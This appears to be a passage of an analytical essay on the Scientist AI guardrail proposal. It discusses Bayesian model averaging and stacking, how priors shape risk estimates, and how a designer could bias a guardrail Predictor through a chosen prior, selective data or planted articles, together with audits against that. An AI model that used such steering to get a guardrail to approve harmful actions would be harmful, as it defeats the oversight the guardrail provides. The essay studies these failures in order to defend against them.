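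Comparing models is harder when they have different unknowns, since they may share no quantity whose posteriors we can compare. Jewson mentions comparing their predictions instead. For the Scientist AI, each prior defines its own P_n, so developers would need to train a Predictor for each prior or build one that takes the prior as an input. A guardrail could then block an action if any reasonable prior put the risk above the limit, though with a broad set of priors it would block many actions.

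### Enlarging the model or blending several

When a model fails a check, Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger model that contains the old one as a special case. In a study of American state legislatures, Gelman and a colleague first assumed that redrawing district boundaries shifted the advantage between the parties by a constant amount. A graph showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect depend on the previous advantage, they found that redrawing boundaries mainly reduced any existing advantage.

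This repair takes work, and often people just have several separate models. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

- **M-closed.** One of the models on the list is true, but nobody knows which.
- **M-complete.** The true model is not on the list. People could write down a fuller model but use the listed ones because they are easier to work with or explain.
- **M-open.** The true model is not on the list, and nobody can write it down.

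The usual method, *Bayesian model averaging*, weights each model's prediction by its posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a Scientist AI that would do this on a huge scale, answering questions by averaging the predictions of all theories. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call the method flawed in the M-open setting, where the true model is not among the candidates, because with enough data it puts all the weight on the KL projection, the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence.

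They recommend *stacking*, which chooses the weights by how well the blend predicts data that the models have not seen. For each record, we fit every model to all the other records and note the probability it gives to the one left out. We then choose weights w that are not negative and add up to one, so as to maximise

the sum, over all records, of log(w₁ × model 1's probability + w₂ × model 2's probability + …)

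For the coin with a true chance of 0.6, the models 0.3 and 0.8 have nothing to fit, so leaving records out changes nothing. The score is highest when the blend's chance of heads matches the observed share. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the weights are 0.4 on the first model and 0.6 on the second, and the prediction is

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6

Model averaging predicts 0.80 from the same flips.

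Yao and colleagues tested several methods of choosing or combining models on simulated data. In one experiment, 15 variables affected the outcome and each of 15 models used only one of them. Stacking predicted best, even with small samples. Model averaging predicted better than picking a single model, but this advantage disappeared with more data because model averaging settled on one model. In a second experiment, the largest model was the true one. Nearly every method identified it once the sample was large enough, but model averaging did not, because of the priors on each model's parameters.

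Those priors can strongly affect model averaging even when they barely affect the estimates within a model. Suppose a model contains an unknown that is probably between −1 and 1, and its prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Widening the prior to 1,000 hardly changes the estimate of the unknown, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about 100. Stacking is much less sensitive to the width of the prior.

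Duplicate models are another problem for model averaging. Yao and colleagues drew data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and considered eight models, centred on 1 through 8. With 15 measurements averaging exactly 3.4, the odds favour the model centred on 3 over the one centred on 4 by about 4.5 to 1. If the list contained five copies of the model centred on 4, together they would be slightly ahead. In their simulations, model averaging got worse as they added copies, while stacking was unaffected. This matters for methods that use a language model to write many candidate programs, since some will be near copies of each other.

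Stacking can also be unstable in small samples, and Yao and colleagues found that their shortcut for the leave-one-out calculation worked poorly with fewer than five data points per unknown. Nor can a blend match every true distribution, a limitation that *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) also raises. For example, no mixture of the eight bell curves gives exactly the one centred on 3.4. Yao and colleagues think a long list of models will usually come close enough, but they still prefer to fit one larger model where possible.

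*Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) extends stacking to quantities that vary over space and time. In simulations with the true model left out of the nine candidates, predictions were more variable but broadly as good as when it was included. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) presents stacking for Bayesian neural networks as an alternative to ordinary averaging, which is unsuitable when the true model is missing.

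### Two targets for the same data

Jewson lists several recent methods that change the Bayesian posterior to suit prediction. In the total that the posterior minimises, the term for fit scores each hypothesis separately and then averages the scores. One way to aim at prediction is to average the hypotheses' probabilities first and score the blend. For the coin, with equal prior weights and 60 heads in 100 flips, the results are:

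| Quantity optimised | Weight on 0.3 | Weight on 0.8 | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each hypothesis, plus distance from the prior (the posterior) | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0.800 |
| Score of the blend, plus distance from the prior | 40.4% | 59.6% | 0.598 |
| Score of the blend on held-out records (stacking) | 40% | 60% | 0.600 |

Each row has one best answer, and a network could be trained toward any of the three. An objective that is zero only at the stacked prediction would penalize a hidden preference just as an objective that is zero only at P_n does. Under misspecification, the Bayesian posterior and the best available predictor are different targets, and the fact that an objective has a single minimum is no reason to choose one target over the other.

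Uniqueness can also fail if the scoring rule is unsuitable. An older version of stacking scores a blend only by how close its average is to the data. If the measurements average 3.4, a blend of 60% of the bell curve centred on 3 and 40% of the one centred on 4 scores perfectly, but so does a blend of 66% of the one centred on 1 and 34% of the one centred on 8. The first blend gives a 63% chance of a value between 2.4 and 4.4, and the second gives 5%. A system trained with this objective could end up with either.

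With a large enough hypothesis space, the two targets coincide. A program can flip a 0.8 coin 60% of the time and a 0.3 coin otherwise, so the space of all programs contains the blend. If describing the blend takes ten more bits than describing the 0.8 coin alone, the evidence makes up for the extra length after about 66 flips. This space is an extreme form of Gelman and Shalizi's larger model. The targets differ again when a network can represent only some of the programs.

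Unlike stacking weights, posterior weights are probabilities that a model is true. If 0.6 were added to the list of coins, the posterior would settle on it, while stacking would score 0.6 alone exactly the same as the 40–60 blend. Stacking also needs recorded outcomes to score, and a claim that nobody has checked has no recorded truth value to hold out. Much of the Scientist AI's dataset would be testimony, and stacking on it would favour models that are good at predicting what people write.

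Repairs must also respect the ban on training signals from consequences. Bengio and colleagues (2026) let developers choose between versions of the network only by measures calculated from the fixed dataset. If people later observe what happened after a forecast was released, developers can add the observation to a larger dataset for a new training run. They could therefore still follow Box's cycle between runs. But changing the prior or the hypothesis space, unlike adding records, defines a new P_n, and two teams that see the same failed check may choose different repairs.

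### What past records cannot reveal

All of these methods compare a model with collected data. Suppose a plant has run for 1,000 days without an accident. The chance of this record is 99.9% if the daily risk is one in a million and 90% if it is one in ten thousand. Both models pass, though their risk estimates differ by a factor of 100. The chance of the record falls below 5% only if the daily risk is above about 0.3%.

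Predictions about the future also need an assumption that links it to the past. Some theorems guarantee, without any assumptions about where the data came from, that Bayesian predictions will have done almost as well as the best single model in the hypothesis space. Gelman and Shalizi point out that these guarantees cover only past performance, not unseen cases. Developers could train a system on records up to 2020 and test it on later ones to see whether the patterns it learned have lasted until now. The test could not show whether those patterns would survive an unprecedented change, such as many people starting to rely on the system's own forecasts.

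A model can also pass every possible check on its records and still be wrong about what explains them. For example, no statistic calculated from the factory records can separate the corrosion and age models of the leaking pipes. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that putting a prior on such a question resolves it. They think reporting the range of answers that the data allow fits scientific norms better. For a randomly chosen factory that adopts the solvent, that range is a 20% to 30% chance of a leak. A guardrail with a 25% limit would need a separate rule for what to do when the limit falls inside the range.

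## Whether value judgements enter the prior

When a guardrail's limit falls inside the range of risk estimates that the data allow, somebody has to make a value judgement about whether to block an action or risk an accident. Whether choosing a prior also involves a value judgement is less obvious. The question matters most where evidence is thin and people disagree about policy, because the prior then determines much of the answer.

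### Two flat priors for one unknown

Climate scientists have met this problem with *climate sensitivity*, the eventual rise in global temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. They also describe the same unknown by the *feedback parameter*, the extra heat the Earth radiates to space for each degree of warming. Doubling the carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, so

sensitivity = 3.7 ÷ feedback

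Someone who wants to express ignorance could treat every value of sensitivity as equally likely, or every value of feedback. The two priors disagree, as they did for the sides and volumes of the cubes. If both quantities range from 0.37 to 10, the probability that sensitivity exceeds 6 °C is 42% under a uniform prior on sensitivity and less than 3% under a uniform prior on feedback.

Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, tried both priors on the same data. For the warming since the nineteenth century, they used the model

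warming = sensitivity × net heating ÷ 3.7

where net heating is the extra heat trapped so far, minus the part that the planet is still absorbing. They put the warming at 0.77 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.08 °C for natural variation. The net heating is much less certain, partly because airborne particles cancel an unknown share of it. If it is 1.5 watts per square metre, the sensitivity is 1.9 °C, and if it is 0.5, the sensitivity is 5.7 °C. High sensitivities are therefore hard to rule out, and the prior has the most influence there.

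They also tried a long-tailed prior, half of a Cauchy curve, which gives a 50% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5 °C. The table gives the 5th to 95th percentile range of sensitivity, in °C, for three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Uniform in sensitivity | Uniform in feedback | Half-Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last ice age | 1.0–4.2 | 0.5–3.0 | 1.0–3.8 |
| Warming since the nineteenth century | 1.2–6.3 | 1.0–3.1 | 1.1–5.0 |
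| Year-to-year variation | 1.2–6.9 | 1.1–3.2 | 1.2–5.2 |

In the last two rows, the uniform prior on sensitivity gives an upper limit about twice as high as the uniform prior on feedback.

A uniform prior on sensitivity also needs a maximum, which is hard to justify. The year-to-year evidence puts the feedback at 2.3, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A feedback of zero, which would mean an infinite sensitivity, is 3.3 standard deviations away, so its likelihood is about 1/220 of the peak. The likelihood never falls below that fraction, however high the sensitivity, so each degree added to the maximum adds weight to the tail. In a blog post, *once more into breech dear friends once* (2008), Annan reported that raising the maximum from 10 °C to 20 °C could more than double the expected cost of climate change. The same researchers had used both maxima in consecutive papers.

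Costs depend heavily on the tail because damage probably grows faster than temperature. If it grows with the square of the warming, damage at 6.3 °C is about four times that at 3.1 °C. *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty* gives a reason to expect a smaller gap. The higher the sensitivity, the longer the planet takes to reach its final temperature, and economists give less weight to later losses.

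A half-Cauchy prior can give an infinite expected loss. Its tail shrinks as the inverse square of the sensitivity, so if losses grow with the square of the sensitivity and have no ceiling, each extra degree adds about the same amount to the expected loss. In *uniform prior dead at last* (2009), Annan acknowledged that this happens with such a prior under some economists' assumptions, even for a tiny increase in carbon dioxide and almost regardless of the observations.

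More evidence reduces the effect of choosing one prior over the other. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2024) draws lessons from a 2020 assessment that both had worked on, which combined the warming record and past climates with what physicists know about clouds, ice and water vapour. With this evidence, the uniform prior on feedback gave a sensitivity of 2.3–4.7 °C, and the uniform prior on sensitivity gave 2.4–5.7 °C.

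Other choices can matter as much as the prior. Marvel and Webb compared two published accounts of the last ice age, one with about 5 °C of cooling and one with about 6 °C. The accounts also differed on how much heat the planet had lost. With the same uniform prior on feedback, the estimated climate sensitivity was 1.2–3.7 °C using one account and 2.6–4.7 °C using the other.

### The sceptic and the enthusiast

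Medical statisticians sometimes choose opposing priors on purpose. In a trial published in 2018, doctors gave 124 patients with severe lung failure early treatment with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and gave another 125 standard care. Within 60 days, 44 patients in the first group and 57 in the second had died. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual test.

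Suppose a sceptic's prior is centred on no effect, with a 5% chance that the machine cuts the risk of death by a third or more. An enthusiast's prior is centred on a cut of one third, with a 5% chance that the machine does no good. Treating the logarithm of the risk ratio as normally distributed, we get:

| Prior | Chance that the machine saves lives | Chance that it cuts deaths by a third or more |
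|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 91% | 4% |
| Enthusiastic | 99% | 20% |

Ewan Goligher and colleagues reanalysed the trial with a range of such priors and found that the probability of some benefit was between 88% and 99%. The two camps would agree that the machine probably helps but disagree about how much, which matters because the treatment is expensive and has risks.

A hospital that required 95% certainty would adopt the machine on the enthusiast's analysis but not on the sceptic's. For a trial of this size, using the sceptical prior has the same effect as using a flat prior and raising the requirement from 95% to 97.4%. David Spiegelhalter and other statisticians who developed these methods suggested stopping a trial early for success only when the results would convince a sceptic, and for failure only when they would convince an enthusiast. That policy is sensible, but it makes the choice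 of prior depend on which mistake would be worse.

### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

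In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to decisions scientists make before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists examined slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline slides as tumours will raise more false alarms, and one who doesn't will miss more hazards.

Richard Jeffrey had answered Rudner in 1956 by arguing that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to others, who know what is at stake. The same hypothesis can bear on many decisions, so no single standard of evidence would suit them all. For example, a vaccine for children needs to meet a stricter standard than one for animals. The Scientist AI divides the work in a similar way. The Predictor reports a probability, while people choose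 the guardrail's limit and specify the harms it covers.

Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that a person can have a degree of belief without accepting any statement about it.

Jeffrey's reply works for someone who already has a definite degree of belief. But a uniform prior on sensitivity and a uniform prior on feedback may both fail to match what a researcher believes, and the researcher can work out beforehand which will give the higher upper limit. Choosing between them then resembles the pathologist's decision about a borderline slide, and the reply doesn't remove the inductive risk. In a comment under his 2008 post, Annan presumed that climate scientists had settled on a maximum of 10 °C because it gave results that were frightening enough without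 being absurd, but he offered no evidence of their motives.

The costs of error are better kept out of the prior, because the expected loss already includes them. Suppose an engineer believes that a dam has a 4% chance of failing, that failure would cost £100 million, and that strengthening the dam would cost £6 million. The expected loss is £4 million, so the owner does nothing. If the engineer reports 8% because a failure would be terrible, the expected loss becomes £8 million and the owner pays for the work. But the £100 million already measured how terrible a failure would be, so the calculation counts the same concern twice. If the owner has left some of the harm out of the £100 million, it would be better to correct that figure, which everyone can see.

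Annan and Hargreaves (2007) argued in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* that estimates meant to support policy have to represent what the researchers actually believe. This rules out using a flat prior as a formality, but values can still have some influence because people have limited time and decide which results to question. An analyst who rechecks the prior only when a risk looks too low will tend to report higher risks, even if every recheck is honest.

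### Disputed claims in AI systems

Current AI systems can change their answers for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested whether answers depend on who seems to be asking. Some questions were politically charged but factual, such as whether humans cause climate change. The researchers labelled each yes-or-no answer as liberal or conservative, balanced the questions so that "yes" was not usually the liberal answer, and fitted a statistical model relating traits such as the user's gender to the answers. The factual answers changed with the way the user wrote.

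*Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured political stance instead of factual accuracy. Replacing a contested term with the opposing side's term moved the stance of openly available models toward that side by an average of 0.88 points. Building a political assumption into the question moved it by 1.22 points.

Some of this movement may be reasonable. If a question takes x for granted, a Bayesian should answer with the probability of y given x, which can differ from the probability of y. Contested terms can also carry assumptions, as the researchers point out. But the user's gender is not evidence about the cause of climate change, and if a language model supplied the prior, the prior could depend on such details.

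The Scientist AI's dataset records most claims as testimony, so it can include disputed ones without endorsing them. If an activist writes that a tax destroys jobs, both sides can accept that the activist wrote it. Sentences that may be neither true nor false, such as Bengio and colleagues' examples "Hello!" and "Red is the best color", also become records of what somebody said. Bengio and colleagues argue that this avoids taking sides in philosophy, since people who disagree about whether moral claims can be true still agree that a certain person said "torture is wrong". They also say that the Scientist AI, like human scientists, is not guaranteed to converge to the moral truth, and that their accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

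This settles what goes into the dataset, but someone may still ask whether the tax destroys jobs. Suppose one school of economists says it does and another says it doesn't, and we count each school as a single independent source. If we start from even odds and our prior is that the first school is right 80% of the time and the second 60%, the odds that the tax destroys jobs are 4 ÷ 1.5, or 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. If we swap the reliabilities, the probability is 27%. Past claims that have since been checked would help show which school is more reliable. Where there are few of these, a prior that trusts one school more has much the same effect as taking its side.

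The system's designers have to decide whether moral claims can be true or false. If they treat "the tax is unfair" as a claim that could be true, the system will give it a probability, which may depend mostly on the prior. If they treat it as an expression of preference, the system can only report who holds that view.

Jeffrey's reply doesn't apply to the records that the designers enter as facts. These can include measurements, proofs, and scientific statements such as "the Earth orbits the Sun". Conditioning on a fact sets its probability to one, which is acceptance in Rudner's sense, and someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Bengio and colleagues limit the risk of entering a false statement as fact by treating statements as testimony by default, and they recommend data-quality checks and more cautious answers where errors are possible.

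### Who chooses, and how many priors to publish

Marvel and Webb recommend that the organisers of future climate assessments ask many experts for their priors and state those priors openly. They say that almost no earlier assessment made clear how it had resolved disagreements among experts. Asking for priors separately from the evidence makes it easier to see whether two experts disagree about the data or started with different beliefs. But somebody has to choose the experts, and experts with the same training may make the same mistakes.

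Another proposal is to publish only the likelihood and let readers draw their own conclusions, as a commenter on Annan's 2008 post suggested. Annan replied that if climate scientists can't choose a sensible prior, politicians and economists are unlikely to do better, and that the likelihood depends on judgements too. Leaving out the prior can also mean assuming one without stating it. In an example from Annan and Hargreaves, someone times a stone dropped from a colleague's head height at 0.60 seconds, with a stopwatch error of 0.25 seconds. Treating this measurement as a probability distribution for the true time implies a 16% chance that the colleague is under 60 centimetres tall. This amounts to using a uniform prior on the time, which ignores what everyone knows about people's heights.

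The climate scientist Judith Curry thinks we know too little about climate sensitivity to describe it with a single distribution. In *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), she prefers methods that give each claim a lower and an upper probability. Publishing results under several priors is a simpler way to show some of the same uncertainty. It also fits Jeffrey's reply fairly well, because people with different values can check a factual claim such as "with this prior, the upper limit is 6.3 °C".

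The choice of which priors to include still matters. Annan warned that an unreasonable enough prior can produce any answer, and that including a very wide one would let people keep saying that they "cannot rule out" an extreme result. Assessors therefore have to justify leaving some priors out, and people who expect to lose from a decision have a motive to dispute their reasons.

A guardrail also has to turn the list into a decision. Suppose it blocks a project if the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 6 °C is above 5%, and its only evidence is the warming record. The project fails under the uniform prior on sensitivity and passes under the other two. It would be blocked if failing under any one prior is enough, but approved if the majority decides. Publishing all three results would let the people affected see that the decision depended on this rule, but someone would still have to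 choose the rule by comparing the harm of wrongly approving a project with the harm of wrongly blocking one.

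## Whether prior design can steer predictions, and whether that would be a goal

People who expect to lose from a decision have a motive to dispute the prior behind it, and a stronger motive to choose it themselves. Suppose a guardrail blocks anything with more than a 25% chance of a leak, and the solvent's maker supplies the prior. If the maker assigns 90% prior probability to the theory that old pipes explain the leaks, the estimated chance of a leak at a new factory is 21%, and the guardrail approves the solvent. A network that reports 21% has the correct posterior for that prior.

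LawZero's claim that its AI has no hidden agenda is about goals that might arise in the Predictor itself. In this example, the agenda belongs to the maker and existed before training began. It is less clear whether the Predictor also has a goal and whether the safety theorem covers this case.

### How far a designer could go

A designer can steer a prediction only so far, because it is an average over theories. With only the corrosion and age theories, no prior can bring the estimate below 20%. An estimate of 5% would need another theory that fits all the old records, predicts few leaks in new factories and has most of the weight. On questions that the records bear on, the evidence gradually reduces a bias in the prior. But a designer who has already seen the records can choose a prior to suit them, as with the rigged model that moved Owhadi and colleagues' estimate from 0.5 to nearly 1.

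Leaving a theory out has a more lasting effect, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Bengio and colleagues require the prior to give every causal model in the space a positive probability, but someone still chooses which models the space includes. A weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is also effectively zero for any hazard that has left no accident records. A guardrail that overestimates the danger of a competitor's product can block the tests that would correct its estimate, much as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent never pulls the better lever.

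A designer can also steer predictions by selecting the data while keeping a neutral prior. Suppose a valve fails in 10 of 100 tests, and the dataset includes all 90 passes but only 2 of the failures. Every record is true, but with a uniform prior the estimated failure rate is 3.2%, compared with 10.8% from the full results.

As with the missing coin flips, the posterior can account for omitted failures only as far as the prior does. A 10% failure rate with four out of five failures left out leads to about 2.2% failures among the recorded tests, and so does a 2.2% failure rate with nothing left out. The records can't distinguish these two theories, so the estimate depends on the prior probability that the record-keeper left out failures. Serial numbers on the test certificates would help, because eight numbers would be missing if the first theory were true.

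Bengio and colleagues say that nobody should construct the data so that deploying the posterior has a particular effect. They treat engineered priors and data as a separate concern from the one their theorem addresses, and leave such attacks outside their analysis. They believe that selecting data this way would be difficult, especially once the system labels claims as testimony, and very unlikely to happen by accident.

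The labels weaken attacks that rely on false claims. If someone plants a thousand articles saying that the valve is safe, the posterior can favor a publicity campaign as the explanation. Bengio and colleagues call this partial protection and note that an attacker might corrupt the labelling step itself. But the labels don't correct for the missing valve tests, since the 92 that remain are direct measurements and properly enter as facts.

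A stronger obstacle is that nobody can compute P_n exactly, so a designer can't foresee every effect that selecting data will have on the answers to millions of other questions. This makes an elaborate plan hard to carry out. It is much less of an obstacle for someone who cares about a single question that few other records are relevant to.

### Danger as P_n measures it

LawZero's theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Definition 5.15 in the 2026 paper specifies what "dangerous" means. The designers name a harmful event H and a limit, A_safe, on how much the system may add to its risk. A Predictor's danger is

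a_H(Q) = (log-odds of H if the system releases Q's answers behind the guardrail) − (log-odds of H if it releases nothing)

where a negative difference counts as zero. The Predictor is dangerous if a_H(Q) is greater than A_safe. Both log-odds come from P_n.

Suppose a Predictor releases some advice about a new coolant. On one theory, following the advice raises the chance of an explosion from 0.01% to 10%, and on another it doesn't affect that chance. No record distinguishes the two theories, and A_safe allows the odds of an explosion to rise by a factor of 1.1.

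| Weight that P_n gives the hazard theory | Estimated chance of an explosion after the advice | Factor by which the odds rise | Is the Predictor dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01% | 102 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0101% | 1.01 | No |
| None | 0.01% | 1 | No |

The same network with the same answers is dangerous in the first row and safe in the other two. If the hazard theory is true, the advice multiplies the odds by about 1,100 in every row.

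Training would not correct the bias either, because the training error measures distance from P_n. If P_n is the posterior in the second row, a network that outputs 0.0101% has no error, while one that outputs 1.01% has an error of about 0.01 nats on this question. Training would push the second network away from its more cautious answer.

A bias in P_n also gets around the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues illustrate their argument with a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to a hundred users might require a hundred wrongly approved replies for each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. (They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.)

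But if P_n gives too little weight to the theory that constant flattery slowly makes people dependent on a chatbot, that one error lowers the estimated risk of all 10,000 replies together, with no coincidence needed. The error would be honest by Bengio and colleagues' definition, yet its effects would be as well coordinated as those of a deliberate plan.

### Guardrail adequacy

The safety case therefore needs a further assumption about P_n, which Bengio and colleagues call *guardrail adequacy* and explain in Remark 5.28:

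a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe

It means that a system releasing P_n's own answers behind the guardrail would add no more than the allowed risk. The guardrail's rule doesn't guarantee this, because it checks one answer at a time. If the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.01, a thousand answers that each add 0.009 could together add 9, which multiplies the odds by about 8,000. If the number of answers is limited, designers could divide the total allowance among them, but they would first have to establish how the increases combine.

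With unlimited computing power, accuracy and guardrail adequacy would be enough, and the argument about rare Predictors would be unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues offer this simpler result to readers who doubt their assumption about training. The safety case then depends even more on P_n.

The probabilities in this condition also come from P_n. In the last row of the coolant table, the advice adds no risk under P_n, so P_n meets the condition easily. A posterior that gave the hazard more weight might fail the condition if the guardrail let too many slightly risky answers through. Meeting the condition is therefore no evidence that P_n accounts for the relevant hazards.

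Bengio and colleagues also suggest trying to refute their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many networks and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. If they judged danger by P_n's estimates, they would miss the coolant, so they would need estimates of harm from another source, such as accident investigators or physical tests.

### Telling an aim from an error

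Intentions are hard to be sure about, but Bengio and colleagues propose a sign of them that an observer could recognise from behaviour alone: "reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behavior would reach only with vanishing probability". They argue that finding such an outcome requires a search guided by some signal of progress, and that their training process provides no such signal.

For example, after 10,000 steps the marker on the number line is within five places of position 5 about 5% of the time if every forecast is 0.5, and more than 99% of the time if the forecasts push it toward 5 from both sides. With every forecast at 0.5, ten separate markers would all end up there only about once in 16 trillion attempts.

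If the prior put all its weight on the steering forecasts, P_n itself would show this sign. The sign can therefore show that there is an aim without showing whose it is. Four kinds of prior illustrate the difference.

Suppose the designers know nothing about pipes, and their preference for short programs happens to favour the wrong theory of the leaks. On a hundred unrelated questions, such a prior would err in the solvent maker's favour on some and against it on others, without anyone intending either result. A single error could still do as much damage as a deliberate one.

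Suppose developers build a prior from English engineering texts, and it favours the materials that English-speaking engineers have used for longest. On 20 questions comparing an old steel with a new plastic, it favours the steel every time. These errors share a cause, the engineers' habits, and nobody intended them. If each error were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of this result would be about one in a million, so a test that assumed independence would wrongly suggest intention. A test for intention therefore has to allow for unintended errors that share a cause.

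A more useful test is to look for questions where habit and interest would favour different answers. If the steelmaker also sells a new plastic, a bias toward familiar materials should favour its steel and count against its plastic, while a bias meant to help the company should favour both.

Some slants do reflect somebody's goal. If an industry paid for much of the writing about a material, its aims may have influenced which theories have short names. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people's interests shape human science, and don't consider this a defect. They cite the philosophers Donna Haraway and Helen Longino, among others, for the view that acknowledging one's position strengthens objectivity. They want the Scientist AI to be more detached than human scientists because they aren't sure that AI can handle the responsibility of taking a position. The people who choose its prior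 could still acknowledge their own positions.

When a designer biases the prior on purpose, the goal clearly belongs to the designer, but LawZero's tests give different answers on whether the Predictor shares it. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero says that a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs, in a very minimal sense, if those consequences influence the outputs in some way. The solvent maker chose the prior for the sales it would bring, so expected sales influenced the answer of 21%, though only through the maker. Fornasiere and colleagues' example of a classifier with an artificial double weight on one class also suggests that the Predictor has a preference. But the Predictor has no preference by the test of consequence-invariance, because that test takes the prior as given.

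One way to decide whether the Predictor has its maker's goal is to ask what would happen if the maker stopped selling the solvent and started selling a rival product. An agent that shared the maker's goal would begin to warn people about the solvent. The Predictor would go on reporting 21%, just as a rigged scale goes on overcharging customers after the shop changes hands. It seems better to describe the Predictor as a tool of the maker's goal than as having that goal. This description fits less well if the prior makes the answers adapt to circumstances, as the steering forecasts do. People affected by such a system would have little reason to care whether the aim was in the prior or in the network.

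In Christiano's argument about malign priors, the posterior is dominated by a hypothesis containing beings who aim to shape the predictions. Bengio and colleagues are right that P_n can model such beings without having an objective of its own, but its predictions would still adapt to circumstances because the beings would. If the hypothesis is false, these beings exist only in the calculation, and no one in the real world has this aim. Investigating the designers' motives would therefore reveal nothing wrong.

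Selection can also produce bias without anybody intending it. Suppose 64 companies sell guardrails with priors that differ only by accident, and every year customers who want fewer delays abandon the half whose guardrails block the most projects. After six years, only the company with the most permissive prior is left. The ban on training signals from consequences doesn't cover customers choosing between finished products.

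### Publishing, comparing and auditing priors

Motive matters for safeguards because it affects where the errors fall. Suppose the data leave 1,000 questions open, ten of them very important. An ignorant prior that is badly wrong on 100 of the questions will be wrong on about one of the important ones. If auditors check 50 questions at random, they will almost certainly find some of these errors. A designer who wants to steer the important answers needs only ten errors, and the same check would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Auditors therefore need to concentrate on the questions with the highest stakes.

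Publishing the prior would let outsiders look for such errors, but it wouldn't show how the designer chose it. Suppose there are 20 defensible priors, each with an independent 5% chance of leading to approval of a dangerous project. A designer who tries them all has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does, and can then publish and defend it. It would be safer to make designers commit to a prior before they see the predictions it produces, or publish every prior they tried.

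Several independent teams could each choose a prior, with the median of their estimates as the prediction. If two honest teams estimate a risk at 0.8% and 1.2%, and a third deliberately reports 0.01%, the median is 0.8%. With three teams, one dishonest team cannot move the median outside the range of the other two estimates, though two working together can. However, taking the median separately for each question can produce contradictory answers. Blocking an action whenever any team's estimate is too high would protect better against underestimated risks, but would let a single team veto a competitor's product.

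How much the teams add depends on how independent they are. If each of the three teams has a 10% chance of missing a hazard, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If half of each team's risk of missing it comes from a textbook that all three have read, they all miss it about 5% of the time.

An audit of the hypothesis space could start with known theories. Auditors could take the causes of past disasters, remove the records of those disasters and everything written about them since, and see how much weight the posterior gives to each real cause. They can count the bits in a particular program but not the total weight of all the programs that mean the same thing, so they would have to rely on a trained Predictor to estimate that weight. They could also list questions that experts consider open and look for answers very close to 0 or 1. If the designers had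 left out one side of a dispute, the Predictor would give the other side too much probability.

Fornasiere and colleagues expect the design's explicit causal explanations to make any goals in the network harder to hide. The explanations would also help expose a biased prior, because an auditor could see that the age of the pipes accounts for most of the estimate and ask why that theory has 90% of the weight. But they would show little about theories the designers had left out. Consistency tests would not reveal the bias, because the posterior from any prior follows the laws of probability.

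The choice of prior and data could have much larger effects than the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts, so it would make sense to require explicit, audited criteria for choosing the prior and data too.

Some safeguards don't depend on P_n. *AI Safety* (2026) presents the Scientist AI as one part of a wider system that also includes independent verification and operational controls, and gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. A company could install such a patch on a few machines first and keep a way to remove it. If the patch caused a failure to which P_n had assigned almost no probability, the engineers could stop the rollout without first changing the prior. This works less well for harms that are slow to appear or impossible to undo.
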